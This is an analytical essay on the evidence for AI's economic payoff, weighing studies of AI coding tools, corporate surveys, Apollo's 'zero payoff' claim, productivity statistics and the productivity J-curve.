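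The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. Its pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. At the old workload per reviewer, the company could have processed only 1.5 times as many pull requests as before. Instead, it used software for much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

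There was no obvious drop in code quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written code was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. But these crude checks would miss faults that appear later, or code that nobody at the company still understands.

#### From lines of code to finished programs

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the effect of AI from writing code to releasing software, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who appeared not to be using AI at the time of adoption might have been using it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for autocomplete tools, which suggest the next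 piece of code, and for agents that write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for users.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% |
| Projects contributed to | +14% | +26% |
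| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With agents that work on their own included, the three kinds of tool together raise commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. People may start using a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting the packaging tool Docker was followed by a lasting increase of 23%, so the timing of adoption could explain only a small part of the 109%.

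They explain the shrinking effect with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25. If the two inputs matter equally at a given stage, then

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and so does making it infinite, because by then human effort is the only limit. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the pattern holds for any weights. Better models could raise this ceiling by taking over more of the human stages, or by writing code that needs less checking.

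Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number had risen since mid-2025, though only slightly in one of them. Total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of developers' work.

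#### Practice or better models

He et al. and Demirer et al. disagree about why the gains grow over time. He et al. found that output at the company with the target rose with each developer's accumulated use, which suggests learning. Demirer et al. studied people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gains shrank and levelled off over several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model mattered more than practice. He et al. could not test this, because each new model arrived while use was climbing across the whole company. The disagreement matters for whether further scaling is worthwhile, because if Demirer et al. are right, users get some of the benefit of a better model almost at once.

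A third large study found a far smaller effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Part of the gap arises because Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect on people who adopt a tool, while Daniotti and colleagues average over everyone. The smaller estimate was also published in January 2026, too early to cover the latest agents. Still, the range from 3.6% to 180% shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on the choice of measure.

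### What companies say in surveys

The most widely quoted survey result, that 95% of companies get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fortune (2026) still cited it a year later but called it controversial. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 answers from senior managers at conferences and looked at about 300 publicly announced projects, but none of these was a random sample.

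The 95% figure concerns tools built for a particular task, not general chatbots. NANDA counted such a tool as a success if it got beyond the pilot stage and users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By that standard 5% of organisations had succeeded, but only 20% had run a pilot. One in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and most of the 95% had never tried. The report gave a 40% success rate for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Critics also objected that the definition relied on people's impressions and left little time for a benefit to appear, and that NANDA develops technology for AI agents, which the report recommended. The survey is reasonable evidence that custom projects often failed in early 2025, though not good evidence for any exact percentage.

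*The state of AI in 2026*, a more recent survey published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating earnings was 37%, little changed from 39% in McKinsey's previous survey. McKinsey asked only whether there was an effect, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 5% would give the same answer in both years. Managers also have to guess what their earnings would have been without AI, which is the kind of estimate that METR's developers got wrong.

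A company that says it uses agents may allow them to do very little. PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of executives said their company used agents in at least one part of the business. However, 78% would let agents read company systems but not act on them, and only 2% would let agents run routine work on their own. An agent with read-only access can't take over much of anyone's job. Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI* reports another survey, in which 84% of respondents from Indian financial technology firms had yet to see measurable financial results from AI.

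The US Census Bureau surveys a far larger and more representative sample of businesses, and finds much lower adoption. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. It then widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the figure rose to about 18%. This change of wording made adoption appear to almost double within weeks. On the new question, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Nearly four in five businesses still reported no use. The survey counts a corner shop and a national chain as one business each, which is one reason its figures are so far below McKinsey's.

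### Apollo's claim of "zero" payoff

On 24 October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He compared the seven largest American technology companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. According to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo’s Torsten Slok Warns AI Has Delivered ‘Zero Financial Payoff’ Outside Tech*, inflation-adjusted revenue per employee had climbed to about $780,000 at the seven and stayed around $525,000 at the rest. Profit margins were nearly 30% at the seven and around 10% at the rest.

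Revenue per employee is a weak test of whether AI helps the companies that use it. If an insurer's staff handle 10% more claims with AI, and competition forces it to cut its prices by 9%, its revenue per employee stays about the same. Its customers have gained, but Slok's chart wouldn't show it. The rise at the seven technology companies isn't evidence of a gain from using AI either, since several of them sell chips, cloud computing or models to everyone else. The figure also depends on how it is calculated. In June, *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (Duprey, 2026) quoted Slok's figure for the same seven companies as $270,000, which can't have been calculated in the same way as the $780,000.

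Revenue per employee at companies outside technology hasn't risen noticeably, as it would have if they had used AI to do the same work with far fewer people.

Profit margins are closer to what investors care about, but forces larger than AI affect them. Money & Markets' *Earnings Report Card* (2026) reports that margins at energy companies rose from 8.1% to 15.4% in a year because the war in Iran disrupted fuel supplies. Slok (2026) points out in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* that health-care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began years before ChatGPT. If AI saved a company 2% of its wage bill and wages were 30% of revenue, its margin would rise by 0.6 percentage points before paying for the AI, which is too little to detect among swings of this size.

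Slok's figures are also in some tension with a forecast from the investment bank JPMorgan, which expects companies outside AI and energy to increase their profits by about 10% both this year and next, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan Says AI Boom Is Driving A ‘Rare’ Profit Cycle* (2026). If these companies' margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per employee are both flat, growth that fast would have to come from hiring and rising prices. The forecast suggests that business outside technology is less stagnant than Slok's charts imply, but it doesn't refute him, because his group of companies isn't identical to JPMorgan's and the bank does not credit the profits to the use of AI.

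In Slok's own data, the top 10% of firms account for more than 95% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests a simpler explanation for the missing payoff. If most companies have bought very little AI, we can't learn much from their accounts about what it would do for them. His evidence supports "no visible effect so far" but not the stronger claim of "zero" effect.

### Productivity statistics and the investment boom

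Statisticians measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that remains after allowing for extra labour and equipment, so it comes closer to measuring how well an economy uses its workers and equipment. Slok sees no clear acceleration in total factor productivity in the United States.

Labour productivity looks better. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that it had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and that the benefits of AI were becoming visible. Both economists could be right about their own measure, because giving workers more equipment raises output per hour without raising total factor productivity. One good year is also weak evidence, because official figures change as better data come in, and output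 per hour can rise for other reasons, such as companies hiring fewer people while sales hold up.

A rough calculation shows how little the statistics could reveal at this stage. The effect of a new tool on national output is approximately

share of the economy that the affected work makes up × increase in its productivity.

Suppose software development makes up 2% of the economy. If AI makes it 180% more productive (the figure for commits), national output rises by 3.6%. If the true gain is 30% (the figure for releases), output rises by 0.6%, or 0.2 points a year over three years. Annual productivity growth often varies by more than a point for unrelated reasons, so the smaller effect would be too small to detect in national statistics. AI would have to help in many more occupations, or help developers ship far more software than they seem to, before the effect could be detected.

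#### Investment is a cost before it is a return

AI has already raised economic growth in another sense, through the building of data centres. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. When a company builds a data centre, it adds the same amount to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not anyone uses it, so figures like this don't prove that using AI brings economic benefits, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

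The 92% also leaves out imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $60 billion of that goes on foreign chips, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP by only $40 billion. And investment adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. If spending rises from $400 billion one year to $700 billion the next, it adds $300 billion to demand, but if it then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing further. Any return on the investment comes later, as higher output from the companies that use the machines.

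### How far the three kinds of evidence conflict

The sharpest conflict is between what people report and what researchers measure. Technical workers say they are three times as fast, while the best trial data for early 2026 show savings of 4% and 18%. The trial figures are probably too low and the survey answers too high, but there is no good estimate of where between them the true figure lies. He and colleagues' main estimate of 1.46 falls in that range, but it comes from a single company where conditions were very favourable.

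McKinsey and Apollo differ mostly in wording. More than a third of companies can see a real benefit from AI that is too small to show up in the totals. If AI raised profit by 3% at 37% of companies and the rest gained nothing, total profit would rise by about 1.1%. With unchanged revenue, an average margin of 10% would become 10.11%, and Slok's chart would look flat.

The trials, surveys and statistics fairly consistently show that AI has its largest effect on individual tasks, and that the effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product, a profit or a national total. This limits what users can gain from better models in the short run. A model that writes code twice as well, for example, is worth much less than twice as much to a company whose code reviewers are already overloaded.

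### The productivity J-curve

Those who expect larger gains reply that important technologies always take time to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) cites the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. According to He and colleagues, their company shows the same pattern, with gains that took most of a year to appear and came with a new way of reviewing code.

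Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a theory, which they call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain staff, redesign jobs and reorganise its data. That work creates something of lasting value, but accountants and statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of sales a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesigning its work, and its annual sales drop from $10 million to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company is building an asset. In the third year all 100 are back at their jobs, each producing $115,000, and measured productivity is 15% above its original level. The company makes up its lost sales during the fourth year. On a chart, the dip and rise in measured productivity look like a letter J.

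Slok is doubtful. Apollo Academy's *Waiting for the AI J-Curve* notes that fierce competition is pushing the price of language models towards zero, whereas an innovator can normally charge high prices until rivals arrive. But low prices are a problem for the developers, and the J-curve concerns the companies that use their models.

A more serious weakness is that supporters can use the theory to explain away any disappointing result. It fits flat productivity, and falling productivity even better, and they can always say that the rise is still to come. Testing it requires a comparison and a deadline set in advance. For example, if companies that reorganised their work around AI in 2024 and 2025 are not producing more per hour by 2030 than similar companies in the same industry that adopted it late or not at all, the theory will have failed for those companies. Researchers could also check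 for the hidden investment. If companies have spent few hours on training and redesign, reorganisation can't be what is holding their productivity down.

Software should provide the earliest test, because its developers started using AI first. If the delay is temporary, releases and use of new programs should begin to catch up with the amount of code as companies find better ways to review it. If the gap that Demirer and colleagues measured is just as wide among developers who have used agents for three or four years, time alone will not remove the bottleneck. A rise in national productivity would confirm the theory only if the companies that use AI most were responsible for the rise.
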